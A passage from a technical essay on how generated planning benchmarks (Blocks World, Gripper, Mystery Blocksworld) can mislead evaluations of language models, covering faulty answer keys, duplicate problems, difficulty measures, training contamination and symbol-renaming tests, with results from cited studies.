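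Four faulty problems hardly matter while models are weak, but they matter more as models improve. If a model solves 103 of the 171 sound problems, only 4 of its 72 failures come from the faulty ones. If it solves 168, the faulty problems account for 4 of its 7 failures, so anyone studying its errors would mostly be studying faulty problems.

Faulty problems can also distort the ranking, because some models may happen to give the wrong official answer. Suppose one model solves 169 sound problems and none of the faulty ones, for a score of 96.6%. Another solves 168 sound problems and matches two wrong official answers, for 97.1%, so the weaker planner ranks first. A model can score 99% on this set only by giving some wrong answers that the benchmark counts as right, so a score that high should worry the tester. The model may have had access to the answer key or made the same mistake as whoever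 wrote it.

Published benchmarks contain faults at rates like these. For *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a test of whether AI agents learn a user's preferences and apply them later, one author checked a random 100 of the 284 released items. In eight, the stated preference did not determine which action was correct. In three, an agent could choose correctly without knowing the preference, which raises scores. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports problems in Natural Plan, Google's benchmark of everyday planning. Some calendar tasks had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one, and the trip-planning key counted a travel day as a day in both cities. The researchers found these faults by hand, after good results on calendars and poor ones on trips made them suspicious. Faults in tasks where models do well are less likely to prompt such a check,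 although a few bad problems distort the comparison most in those tasks.

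## How varied and how hard the generated problems are

A benchmark whose problems are all sound can still be a poor test if many of them are the same problem under different names, or if nearly all of them are easy.

### Distinct problems with three to five blocks

With goals that fix every block's position, three blocks allow 156 instances (13 possible starts, each with 12 possible goals) but, as the first section mentioned, only 26 distinct problems, because the blocks' names make no difference to the task. Starting from an empty-handed robot and three blocks on the table, building A on B on C is the same problem as building C on A on B. Three names can go on three blocks in $3!=6$ ways, so the number of distinct problems is

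$$\frac{13\times 12}{3!}=\frac{156}{6}=26.$$

The division is exact because all six namings of a three-block problem give different instances. The only three-block state that can stay the same after a renaming is the one with every block on the table, and the start and goal can't both be that state. Some four-block problems are symmetric. For example, if all four blocks start on the table and the goal is A on B and C on D, swapping A with C and B with D changes nothing, so the problem has 12 distinct namings instead of 24. Dividing by $n!$ therefore gives only a lower bound for four or more blocks, though a close one.

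| Blocks | States | Instances | Instances divided by $n!$ | Distinct problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 156 | 26 | 26 |
| 4 | 73 | 5,256 | 219 | 223 |
| 5 | 501 | 250,500 | 2,087.5 (so at least 2,088) | 2,104 |

The exact figure for four blocks consists of 215 problems with 24 namings each and eight with 12.

If a tester draws 600 instances at random, 200 of each size, they will include on average all 26 three-block problems, about 132 of the four-block problems and about 191 of the five-block problems, for a total of roughly 350 distinct problems. PlanBench also has 600 Blocks World instances, and Valmeekam and colleagues chart how these vary in number of objects and shortest plan length. A count of distinct problems would also be useful. It could be higher or lower than 350, depending on the mix of sizes and on how many blocks the goals leave out.

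The easiest way to get more variety is to add blocks. Six blocks can be arranged in 4,051 states (sequence A000262 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences), which means at least 22,787 distinct problems. Generating more small instances quickly stops adding variety. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports generating 40,000 Blocks World samples with three to seven blocks and notes that the simpler combinations run out. An even split would require 8,000 samples of each size, but fewer than 8,000 distinct instances exist for three blocks or for four.

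Repetition also matters when testers put worked examples in the prompt. In one setup in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024), the examples need the same number of steps as the test problem, and the researchers exclude the example instances from the test. An example could still easily be the test problem with the blocks renamed, because only eight distinct three-block problems with complete goals need exactly four actions.

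### Counting distinct problems in other domains

A program can find problems that differ only in the names of their objects. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, turn a state and its goal into a graph of objects and facts. They then use nauty, a standard tool, to convert the graph into a form that is identical for all renamings. They also prove that two states that differ only in object names have the same shortest plan length.

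In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries $n$ balls from room A to room B. The balls are interchangeable, as are the grippers, so a state depends only on the robot's room and the number of balls in each room and in the grippers. For each of the robot's two positions, there are $n+1$ possibilities with no ball held, $n$ with one held and $n-1$ with two held, which gives $6n$ distinct states. With 20 balls, there are 120 states, compared with more than a million if the balls are treated as distinct. If every ball starts in A and must end in B, there is only one problem for each number of balls, whatever random seed the generator uses.

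The amount of repetition depends heavily on the goal. Across the Blocks World instances whose goals arrange all the blocks, Drexler and colleagues found 122,000 reachable states, of which about 110,000 were distinct. Where the goal only required one block to be clear, about 3,000 of 31,000 states were distinct, because the other blocks were interchangeable.

### Renamed copies and error bars

A planner that ignores names treats renamed copies of a problem as identical, but a language model receives different text each time. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, point out that a task with eight objects and eight available names has 40,320 possible descriptions, even without reordering the facts. The three-block problem from the first section has six starting facts and two goal facts. Its blocks can be named in six ways and its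 facts ordered in $6!\times 2!$ ways, which gives 8,640 different texts.

Fritzsche and colleagues argue that this is one reason PlanGPT, a transformer trained to write plans, does poorly on problems larger than those it trained on. They trained their own models on pairs of renamed copies and penalized any difference in how a model processed the two. These models did better than PlanGPT in three of four domains. A model may therefore solve one copy and fail another, so including both gives some information about its consistency, but testers shouldn't count the copies as separate problems.

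The usual 95% margin of error on a score $p$ from $N$ problems is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which treats every result as independent. If each distinct problem appears $k$ times, and results on copies of the same problem have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of problems is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of the 156 three-block instances. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the model always solves either all six copies of a problem or none of them, $\rho$ is 1, the effective number of instances is 26, and the margin is 19 points. With $\rho=0.5$, the margin is about 14 points.

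These wider margins are appropriate only if the 26 problems represent a larger class. If the claim is only about three-block problems, the tester has covered all of them, so the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. Even a 19-point margin is too narrow for a claim about Blocks World in general, because three-block problems are not a random sample of all Blocks World problems. Testers could report results by distinct problem and estimate $\rho$ from the copies without any extra testing.

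### Long plans and difficult choices

Testers often measure difficulty by the number of objects, as *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* does. More objects usually mean a longer description and more possible states. But difficulty also depends on the length of the shortest plan, the number of choices at each step, and whether progress on one goal hinders another. These can vary separately, as three examples show. In these examples, a "move" takes a block or disk from one place to another, so a Blocks World move is two PDDL actions.

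| Problem | Objects moved | Fewest moves | Legal moves at each step of a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with ten disks | 10 | 1,023 | 2 or 3 |
| Twenty blocks on the table, to be stacked into one tower | 19 | 19 | 380, falling to 3 |
| Five blocks with interfering goals | 4 | 5 | 4 to 13 |

Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, but a solver who knows the rule has nothing to decide. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Whether the first move goes to the second or third peg depends on whether $n$ is even or odd.

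The twenty-block problem has hundreds of possible first moves, but it is still easy. The goal determines the order for stacking the blocks, from the bottom up, and no block has to be moved out of the way first.

*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) illustrates deadlocks with a five-block problem. At the start, A is on B, B is on C, and D is on E. The goal is A on E, E on B, and D on C. Neither A nor D can move directly to its final position, so the solver has to set one of them aside. If it puts A on the table first, it can then move B to the table, D onto C, E onto B, and A onto E, for a total of five moves. If it puts D on the table first, it still has to set A aside later, and the plan takes six moves. A has to move twice in any plan because it is above B both at the start and in the goal, and moving it first also lets the solver clear C for D.

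In general, if there are $m$ blocks and $q$ are already in their final positions, Gupta and Nau show that the shortest plan has

$$m-q+r$$

moves, where $r$ is the smallest number of blocks that the solver has to set aside. Here that is $5-1+1=5$. Counting $m$ and $q$ is trivial, so all the difficulty of finding a shortest plan is in $r$.

Ten blocks never need more than 20 moves in ordinary Blocks World, but Gupta and Nau found that shortest plans can become exponentially long if table space is limited and the blocks differ in size, as in Tower of Hanoi. A chart of scores against plan length would place ten-disk Hanoi far beyond any ordinary hundred-block problem, although it requires less choice than the five-block problem.

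Well-known test problems may contain little interference. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (Howe and Dahlman, 2002) cites Slaney and Thiébaux's finding that the best-known Blocks World problems were atypical because their plans were short and their shortest solutions were easy to find. Small random instances are not much better. Of the 26 three-block problems, five need two actions, eight need four, nine need six and only four need eight.

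### Phase transitions

With some settings, a generator produces random problems that are almost all easy, even when they are large. Suppose it generates the available actions at random. If there are very few actions, hardly any goal is reachable, and a simple check often shows why. If there are very many, so many routes lead to the goal that a solver can take whichever action looks best and never backtrack. In a fairly narrow range between these extremes, called a phase transition, problems go from mostly unsolvable to mostly solvable. Search tends to be hardest there, because plans are rare but a solver can't quickly rule them out.

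The computer scientist Tom Bylander demonstrated both easy extremes in 1996. Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, studied the hard region with stronger planners and found that Bylander's way of generating problems can leave goals that no action produces. With 20 facts that must all change and 40 random actions that each set two facts to true or false, the chance that no action produces a particular goal fact is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. On average, this makes between two and three of the 20 goals impossible. Rintanen's main alternative gives every fact about the same number of actions that make it true and that make it false.

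With this change, solvable problems were hardest at about two actions per fact, and almost every instance was solvable soon after the ratio passed six. At low ratios, solvable instances were so rare that Rintanen had to test up to 50,000 instances to collect a few hundred. Even with only 20 facts, some of these were too hard for two leading planners to solve in ten minutes. At eight actions per fact, the same generator would readily produce solvable problems, but most of them would be easy.

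Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues (2014), in *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions*, apply the idea to more familiar tasks. In one, a rover has to visit every site exactly once, and the generator connects each pair of sites with probability $p$. For $n$ sites, they set

$$p=\frac{\ln n+\ln\ln n}{n}.$$

For 40 sites, this is about 0.125, so each site has about five neighbours. With far fewer connections, some sites are cut off, and with far more, almost any order works. The planner FF's median solving time peaked near the transition. These problems had only 10 to 40 possible actions, while typical benchmark problems had thousands or tens of thousands.

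Every legal Blocks World instance has a plan, so the yes-or-no question is instead whether a plan exists within a given number of moves. Slaney and Thiébaux (1998), in *On the Hardness of Decision and Optimisation Problems*, found that the difficulty of this question depends on how close the limit is to the minimum number needed.

The number of towers also matters when the task is to find a shortest plan. Many small towers produce few deadlocks, and a few tall ones produce deadlocks that are easy to resolve. According to slides summarizing *Blocks World Revisited*, the hardest 100-block problems have around 14 towers, and the hard region runs from about 10 to 20. The formula for counting states gives ten as the most common number of towers for 100 blocks, so uniform sampling most often produces problems at the edge of the hard region. A generator that built only single towers would produce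 no problems in that region.

All of this work measured how hard the problems are for search programs. The same settings may be hard for language models, but they could also fail on easy problems because the description is long, or do well on hard ones because they recognize the structure.

### Predicting difficulty

Testers would like to know how hard an instance is without solving it. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared several ways to predict shortest plan length, their definition of structural difficulty. They generated 200 instances in each of seven domains and looked for shortest plans by breadth-first search, which tries all one-action plans, then all two-action plans, and so on.

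The best predictor was a classical heuristic based on the same simplification as I2G's solvability check, that facts never become false. It counts the rounds of actions needed to reach each unmet goal in the simplified problem, then adds the counts. In the three-block problem from the first section, B on C takes two rounds and A on B takes three, so the estimate is five. The real minimum is six actions, because the estimate leaves out putting C down.

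The table shows rank correlations with shortest plan length in the three domains that Debnath and colleagues held out for testing. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks the instances in the same order as shortest plan length does.

| Measure | Blocks World | Logistics | Blocks World with meaningless names | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical heuristic | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| Number of unmet goals | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |
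| Number of objects | 0.764 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.657 |

A neural network that Debnath and colleagues built for the purpose averaged only 0.400. The heuristic has a large advantage over object count, but in Logistics it was equivalent to counting goals, because every unmet goal in their version of the domain takes the same number of rounds. In Rovers, one of the training domains, object count barely correlated with plan length (0.051). Instances had between 4 and 15 objects, yet 199 of the 200 had shortest plans of two to five actions.

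The main weakness is that Debnath and colleagues excluded every instance the search failed to solve within 12 actions and 5,000 states. This removed one of the 200 Rovers instances but 74 of the 200 Blocks World instances, mostly the larger ones. Of the 126 that remained, 80 had only two or three blocks. With complete goals, there are only 29 distinct problems of those sizes with different start and goal states. Only nine of the 40 eight-block instances survived, presumably those with unusually short plans. This selection probably weakened the link between object count and plan length, so the gap between 0.931 and 0.657 may be smaller across the full range. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations may not hold for harder instances. At least for Blocks World, the missing plan lengths can be computed with Slaney and Thiébaux's program, which finds shortest plans for up to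 about 150 blocks.

The ranking of measures also depends on what "hard" means. On 60 of the solved Blocks World instances, object count correlated at 0.916 with the number of states that A\*, a different search method, expanded. This is much higher than its correlation with plan length, so object count may be a reasonable guide to search effort in this domain.

Neither plan length nor search effort explains how language models performed. Debnath and colleagues gave four open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, 40 instances per domain. None solved any Logistics instances, while three solved 30% to 40% in Blocks World. Yet among the instances that the search solved, the median shortest plan was similar, at five actions in Logistics and four in Blocks World. Plan length alone also can't explain why one model's success dropped when Debnath and colleagues renamed the symbols. These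 models are weak by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may not show the same gap between domains.

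## What models can learn from a generator's structure

A model may solve large and difficult problems because it has trained on similar ones. Generating new test problems gives only partial protection, because a model may have met any of four things in training:

- the test instance itself, with or without a solution
- the domain, such as the rules of Blocks World
- the generator's distribution, meaning many other problems from the same program, with the same typical sizes, layouts and wording
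- a general solution method, such as a recipe that works for every Blocks World problem

Using new instances rules out only prior exposure to those exact instances. *H$^2$SD* (2026), which tests a training method partly on Sudoku and similar puzzles, suitably claims only that newly generated puzzles "reduce the risk of prior instance exposure". *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) goes further and calls its generated problems "immune to benchmark contamination" because each one is new, but this is true only of contamination by exact copies.

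The other kinds of exposure are increasingly likely because developers now deliberately train models on generated puzzles. These puzzles suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked automatically. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes reinforcement learning in 21 environments, covering subjects that include mathematics, code and puzzles. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on a related model, lists about 12,000 training tasks based on pictures of game and puzzle boards. *TRON* (2026) offers developers 520 generators for visual reasoning tasks, including Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, each with its own answer checker and ten difficulty levels. Both puzzles are also in Reasoning Gym, a public collection of more than 100 types of task, according to Lacombe and colleagues. *ReSyn* (2026) cites several studies in which training on simple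 puzzles improved scores on other reasoning tests, which gives developers a good reason to use such collections. Unless a developer says otherwise, testers should assume that a current model has trained on problems much like theirs.

### Clearing the table

In its simplest form, the Blocks World recipe from the first section clears every block onto the table before building the goal. Suppose there are $n$ blocks, in $k$ towers at the start and $g$ towers in the goal. At the start, $n-k$ blocks sit on other blocks, and each takes one move to reach the table. In the goal, $n-g$ blocks sit on other blocks, and each takes one more move to get there. The total is

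$$(n-k)+(n-g)\;\le\;2(n-1),$$

because there is always at least one tower. A hundred blocks never need more than 198 moves, or 396 PDDL actions. The solver never has to compare alternatives or look ahead. For Sussman's anomaly, the three-block problem from the first section, the recipe takes $(3-2)+(3-1)=3$ moves. That is the minimum, even though the problem is known for its interfering goals.

Carrying out the recipe still takes some skill. A model has to work out how the blocks are stacked from a shuffled list of facts, keep track of hundreds of changes and never name the wrong block. For someone who wants blocks rearranged, a model that does this reliably is a competent problem solver, and marking it down for using a known method would be odd.

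A high score on Blocks World is weak evidence that a model could plan in an unfamiliar domain, because the model may know only the recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the goal. Suppose a model that plans well everywhere would solve 95% of a test set, and a model that knows only the recipe would solve 90%. A correct answer is almost equally likely from either model, so it does little to distinguish them. The recipe also depends on an unusual feature of Blocks World. A solver can put every block on the table from any starting state, and can reach any goal from there. Sokoban has no equivalent safe state, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

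### Procedures in the prompt

Earlier models could fail at planning problems even when they were given a procedure for solving them. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) put procedures into the prompt, using worked examples that explained each step. One prompt demonstrated the clear-the-table procedure, and a more specific one covered only problems where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. They tested both prompts on 261 of these easy single-tower problems, with 3 to 20 blocks.

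GPT-4 solved 3.8% of the problems without examples, 51.3% with the general recipe and 59.3% with the specific one. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did worse than GPT-4 with either recipe. Accuracy fell quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, although the procedure stayed the same. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned the procedure.

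That was a reasonable conclusion about those models, but newer ones can follow a procedure for much longer. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models could solve Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. In a 2026 study by Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro saw one worked example with four blocks and then wrote a valid 766-action plan to stack 104 blocks from 104 different towers. In its successful plans, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of the plan's length, which suggests it followed a procedure step by step. This doesn't show whether the model recalled the procedure or worked it out.

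### Asking for the shortest plan

A test that accepts only shortest plans may not require real planning. The recipe often wastes moves, but how often it fails such a test depends on the instances. Of the 26 distinct three-block problems with complete goals, it produces a shortest plan for 20, or for 22 if the solver also leaves alone any block that is already in its final position.

The recipe does much worse on some larger problems. Swapping the top two blocks of a ten-block tower takes only four moves, but the recipe unstacks the whole tower and rebuilds it, which takes 18. Gupta and Nau's limit of twice the minimum number of moves holds only if the solver leaves correctly placed blocks alone, a condition that Stechly and colleagues omit.

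*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the most detailed test of optimality in language-model plans so far. It compares the length of Gemini 3 Pro's plans with the minimum. In one of the easier problems, 50 blocks stand in six towers and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. The shortest plan takes 11 moves: ten to put those blocks on the table and one to put block 3 on block 16. The basic recipe of unstacking every tower first would take 45. Gemini found the 11-move plan, so it was using a more selective method.

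However, in three of the study's four problem sets, a model can always produce a shortest plan by clearing only the blocks in the way and then stacking. Bohnet and colleagues chose these problems so that they could calculate the minimum plan length with a formula. An optimal plan for one of these problems shows that the model cleared only the blocks it had to, but not that it compared plans.

In the fourth, more informative set, each tower contains two of the blocks that the goal tower needs. Bohnet and colleagues calculate that a shortest plan moves one block of each pair to its final position without setting it down first. Gemini produced valid plans for 18 of the 50 problems. Five were as short as possible, and the other 13 were 20% to 46% too long. In the comparable set with one goal block per tower, it produced valid plans for 14 of 43 problems, and nine were as short as possible. (The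 main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets, but the counts in the appendix give 36% and 33%.) Gemini found valid plans at similar rates in both sets, but it was much less likely to find a shortest plan when the simple method was not optimal.

Bohnet and colleagues reasonably conclude that Gemini had a good strategy for separable goals and used a less efficient one when the goals were interleaved. But the published prompt asks for a correct plan and doesn't mention length, so Gemini may have made some of the extra moves because it wasn't asked to avoid them. The study also covers only one model, and newer ones may do better.

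Classical planners solved far fewer of the large problems than Gemini did, but each planner had only 60 seconds per problem, so this is only weak evidence of what they could do with more time. On the interleaved problems, the planner LAMA found shortest plans for the five smallest, and Gemini found them for three of those five.

Testers can keep a known recipe from passing an optimality test by running it themselves and using only problems where its plan is longer than the shortest possible plan. They can then compare the length of a model's plans with both the shortest possible length and the recipe's. A model that repeatedly matches the recipe's length is probably using the recipe.

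### A model trained only on solutions

A small experiment shows that a model can solve almost every new problem from a generator and still lack a general method. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) generated a million random boards, solved each with an ordinary algorithm, and trained a language model from scratch on only the solutions.

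The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards and made exactly the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of them. It can't have memorized these answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made several wrong moves and then tried to move a blocked tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

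The generator explains this failure. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards has about a one-in-three chance of containing such a board, and a test set of 3,000 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Testing on more random boards from the same generator would therefore be very unlikely to expose the problem.

Bhatia's model was trained only on these solutions, and a large language model with broader training might easily recognize a solved puzzle. But the same failure could occur in a planning benchmark if its generator rarely produces some kind of problem, just as the simple Blocks World generator described earlier rarely produces ten-block towers.

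### Same-generator splits

When developers train a model on generated problems, they set some aside for testing. How they split the problems determines which explanations for a good score they can rule out.

| What the developer holds out | What a good score adds | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random instances from the same generator | The model didn't just store the answers | Regularities in that generator's problems |
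| Larger instances | Its method works beyond the training sizes | A recipe for that domain |
| Instances with a different structure | It doesn't depend on the usual layouts | A recipe for that domain |
| Whole domains | It can work with new rules | Similarities between the domains |
| Another team's benchmark | It doesn't depend on one generator's format | Training on the same kind of task |

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to recover from mistakes in Blocks World. The team generated 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks and held out 30% for testing. The model tries several ways to continue a partial plan, and VAL identifies those that fail. The model then trains on successful steps and on examples of going back to the point before an error.

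The new model solved 50% of the held-out problems, compared with 29% for a version trained only on correct plans and none for the original model. The abstract gives the gain over the correct-plans version as 13 percentage points, but the results table shows 21. The new model solved nearly 700 problems that the correct-plans version did not, but it backtracked in only about 11% of those solutions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from extra training on its own attempts.

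The split between training and test problems is partly by length, because the training problems needed at most 16 actions and some test problems needed about 40. Both trained models did worse as plans got longer, but the new one stayed ahead. This result is better evidence than a purely random split would give, although every problem came from the same Blocks World generator.

A random split can also put renamed copies of a test problem in the training set. Removing duplicates, as Beresnev and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this unless copies with different block names are removed too. For example, if a set contains all 156 three-block instances and 30% are held out at random for testing, each test instance has five renamed copies. The chance that all five are also in the test set is about $0.3^5$, or 0.2%, so almost every test problem would have a copy in training. This matters less for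 larger problems, where a generator produces only a tiny share of the possible instances. Developers can avoid this overlap by keeping all copies of a problem on the same side of the split.

Splitting problems by structure could be a stronger test. For example, a developer could train a model on problems where no blocks are in each other's way and test it on problems with deadlocks. Success would show that the model had learned more than the easy pattern in its training problems.

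### New domains

A model that plans well in the domains it was trained on can fail completely in others. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on generated problems and plans from ten competition domains, including Blocks World, Ferry and Spanner. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two held-out domains, Rover and Briefcase.

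Most failed plans had correct syntax, and relatively few broke an action's preconditions. Instead, the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned to read a new domain's rules well enough to choose legal actions, but not useful ones. Reinforcement learning with VAL as the judge left the score in the new domains at zero.

The model was also sensitive to format in familiar domains. When Belcamino and colleagues removed timestamps, brackets and the end marker from the training plans, its Blocks World score was 4% instead of 90%, although the actions were the same. Some of the difference may come from unstable training, since the score with the original format went from 96% to 50% and then to 90% over three passes through the data. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model or more varied training might give a different result. Their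 experiment still shows that a model can score 83% on new instances and have no ability at all in a new domain.

*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports much better transfer. After training on seven domains, a model's success rate on four others stayed within about five to eight percentage points of its rate on the training domains. But this model only decides which of 21 specialized agents should repair a faulty PDDL description, and the classical planner Fast Downward then searches for the plan. Choosing a repair may carry over to new domains more easily than choosing actions.

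Developers could also train on many more domains. Lacombe and colleagues argue that training on Blocks World alone doesn't prepare a model even for minor variations, so their generator creates random domains as well as random instances. They added its problems, along with logic and other formal tasks, to the training data of models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the models did better on a set of reasoning tests. They have not yet published reinforcement learning results or tested transfer to less formal tasks. A test on new domains from their generator would be much stronger than a test on new Blocks World instances, but it would still be a same-generator test, because the random domains could share regularities that domains written by people don't have.

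### Training that carries over to another benchmark

Zhao and colleagues tested whether training on PlanningBench, whose problems are generated by language models, improves performance on other teams' benchmarks. They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 300 of the generated problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on a similar number of problems that their annotators wrote from scratch. The table shows the percentage of fully correct plans on two travel benchmarks.

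| Training | TravelPlanner | ChinaTravel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 50.9 |
| Problems written by people | 33.9 | 52.4 |
| Generated problems | 46.9 | 58.4 |

The gains are large for so few problems, and they can't come from learning one generator's wording, because the travel benchmarks have their own wording. The comparison with human-written problems also suggests that Zhao and colleagues' way of constructing the data helped. But an earlier batch of about 1,000 generated problems brought no clear gain and made the model worse at following general instructions. The team then favoured problems with a clearly defined best answer, which they think gave the model a more useful reward.

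Zhao and colleagues describe the travel benchmarks as unseen, but PlanningBench includes travel itineraries as a task type, so the result shows transfer to new benchmarks and not necessarily to a new kind of planning. The model also improved from 38% to 53% on Collie, a test of writing text that meets exact constraints. Training may have made it more careful with constraints in general, which would raise travel scores without making it better at finding plans. Developers could test this by training one model on the planning problems with all travel and routing problems removed, and a second on writing tasks with strict constraints. If only the first model improved at travel planning, that would be much better evidence that it had learned something about planning.

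## Testing for memorised structure by renaming symbols

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a tester usually can't find out directly whether a model was trained on a particular domain. The tester can instead use obfuscation, which means replacing the domain's meaningful names with arbitrary ones, leaving the rules unchanged, and checking whether the model's score falls. A model that works purely from the rules in the prompt should do as well as before, and one that relies on what it memorised about blocks or trucks should do worse, though there are exceptions to both predictions.

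### The same action under other names

This is the Blocks World action for picking up a block from the table:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

And this is the same action with short arbitrary names, much like those that Debnath and colleagues used in their prompts:

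```
(:action act1
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (p1 ?x) (p2 ?x) (p3))
  :effect (and (p4 ?x)
               (not (p1 ?x)) (not (p2 ?x)) (not (p3))))
```

The tester must give each name a different replacement and use it throughout the actions, the starting state and the goal. If "clear" and "on-table" both became p1, the hand could pick up the bottom block of a tower, which would change the problem.

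A classical planner is unaffected because it only checks whether two symbols are the same and never uses what they mean. Write $f$ for the renaming. Applying an action and then renaming the result gives the same state as renaming first and then applying the renamed action:

$$f(s_{i+1}) = \big(f(s_i)\setminus f(\mathrm{del}(a_i))\big)\cup f(\mathrm{add}(a_i)).$$

Every plan for the original problem therefore becomes a plan of the same length for the renamed one, and vice versa. Drew McDermott relied on this in 1998, when he introduced renamed domains into the International Planning Competition to check that the planners worked for any domain.

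### Mystery Blocksworld

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same renaming test to language models. In its Mystery Blocksworld, "pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", a block on the table was "planet", and an empty hand was "harmony". A second version used random strings of letters and digits.

GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary instances, one with the misleading words and none with the random strings. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the last two figures only to 26 and 12. When a validator pointed out the errors in failed plans and GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times, it repaired 41 of 50 ordinary instances but only five of 50 with misleading names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success was probably due to "pattern matching rather than reasoning (which should be robust to name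 change)".

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better in September 2024. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on the same 600 instances. The paper also introduced a new version with fresh random strings, because Mystery Blocksworld was public by then and could have been in the training data. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added the random-string result for the smaller o1-mini. The table gives the number of instances solved without a worked example.

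| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

o1-preview produced 317 correct plans in a domain about attacking and feasting, which knowledge about blocks can't explain. The old conclusion was therefore too strong for o1-preview, although the model clearly still benefited from ordinary names. It benefited in Logistics too, solving 94% of 200 instances with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. In Blocks World, it declared 11.5% of the solvable instances impossible when the names were random strings, but none when they were ordinary.

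The last two columns are harder to compare with each other because, for o1, the random-string version was in PDDL and the misleading-word version was in English. The further drop could come from the strings or the format.

### Eight domains and larger problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much broader test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. This was the first version of the comparison with classical planners described in the first section, and they updated it in 2026 with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains and gave each model one attempt per task. The prompt contained the domain, the instance, a checklist of common mistakes and worked examples from two other domains. VAL checked every plan. They then replaced the names of all actions, fact types and objects with random strings and ran the test again.

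The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each model solved in the first version, before and after renaming. LAMA, the classical planner, had 30 minutes per task and solved the same number both times.

| Domain | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 28 | 19 → 3 | 21 → 28 | 21 → 12 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 33 → 28 | 38 → 25 | 38 → 33 |
| Floortile | 10 | 5 → 0 | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 |
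| Miconic | 45 | 27 → 14 | 23 → 9 | 35 → 28 |
| Rovers | 34 | 9 → 5 | 6 → 8 | 14 → 10 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 10 → 0 | 9 → 5 | 15 → 7 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 → 34 | 30 → 39 | 45 → 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 16 → 9 | 22 → 27 | 27 → 21 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 157 → 93 | 155 → 146 | 205 → 152 |

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 did worse in every domain after renaming. Corrêa and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only model that renaming did not severely affect. That is true of its total, which fell by nine tasks, but it solved 32 fewer tasks in four domains and 23 more in the other four. Random strings carry no more information than ordinary names, so the gains need another explanation. Some are probably luck, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, which may have helped it avoid mistakes.

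In the 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with ordinary names and 231 with random strings as names. The best classical planner in that comparison solved 234, so Gemini was slightly ahead before renaming and slightly behind afterwards.

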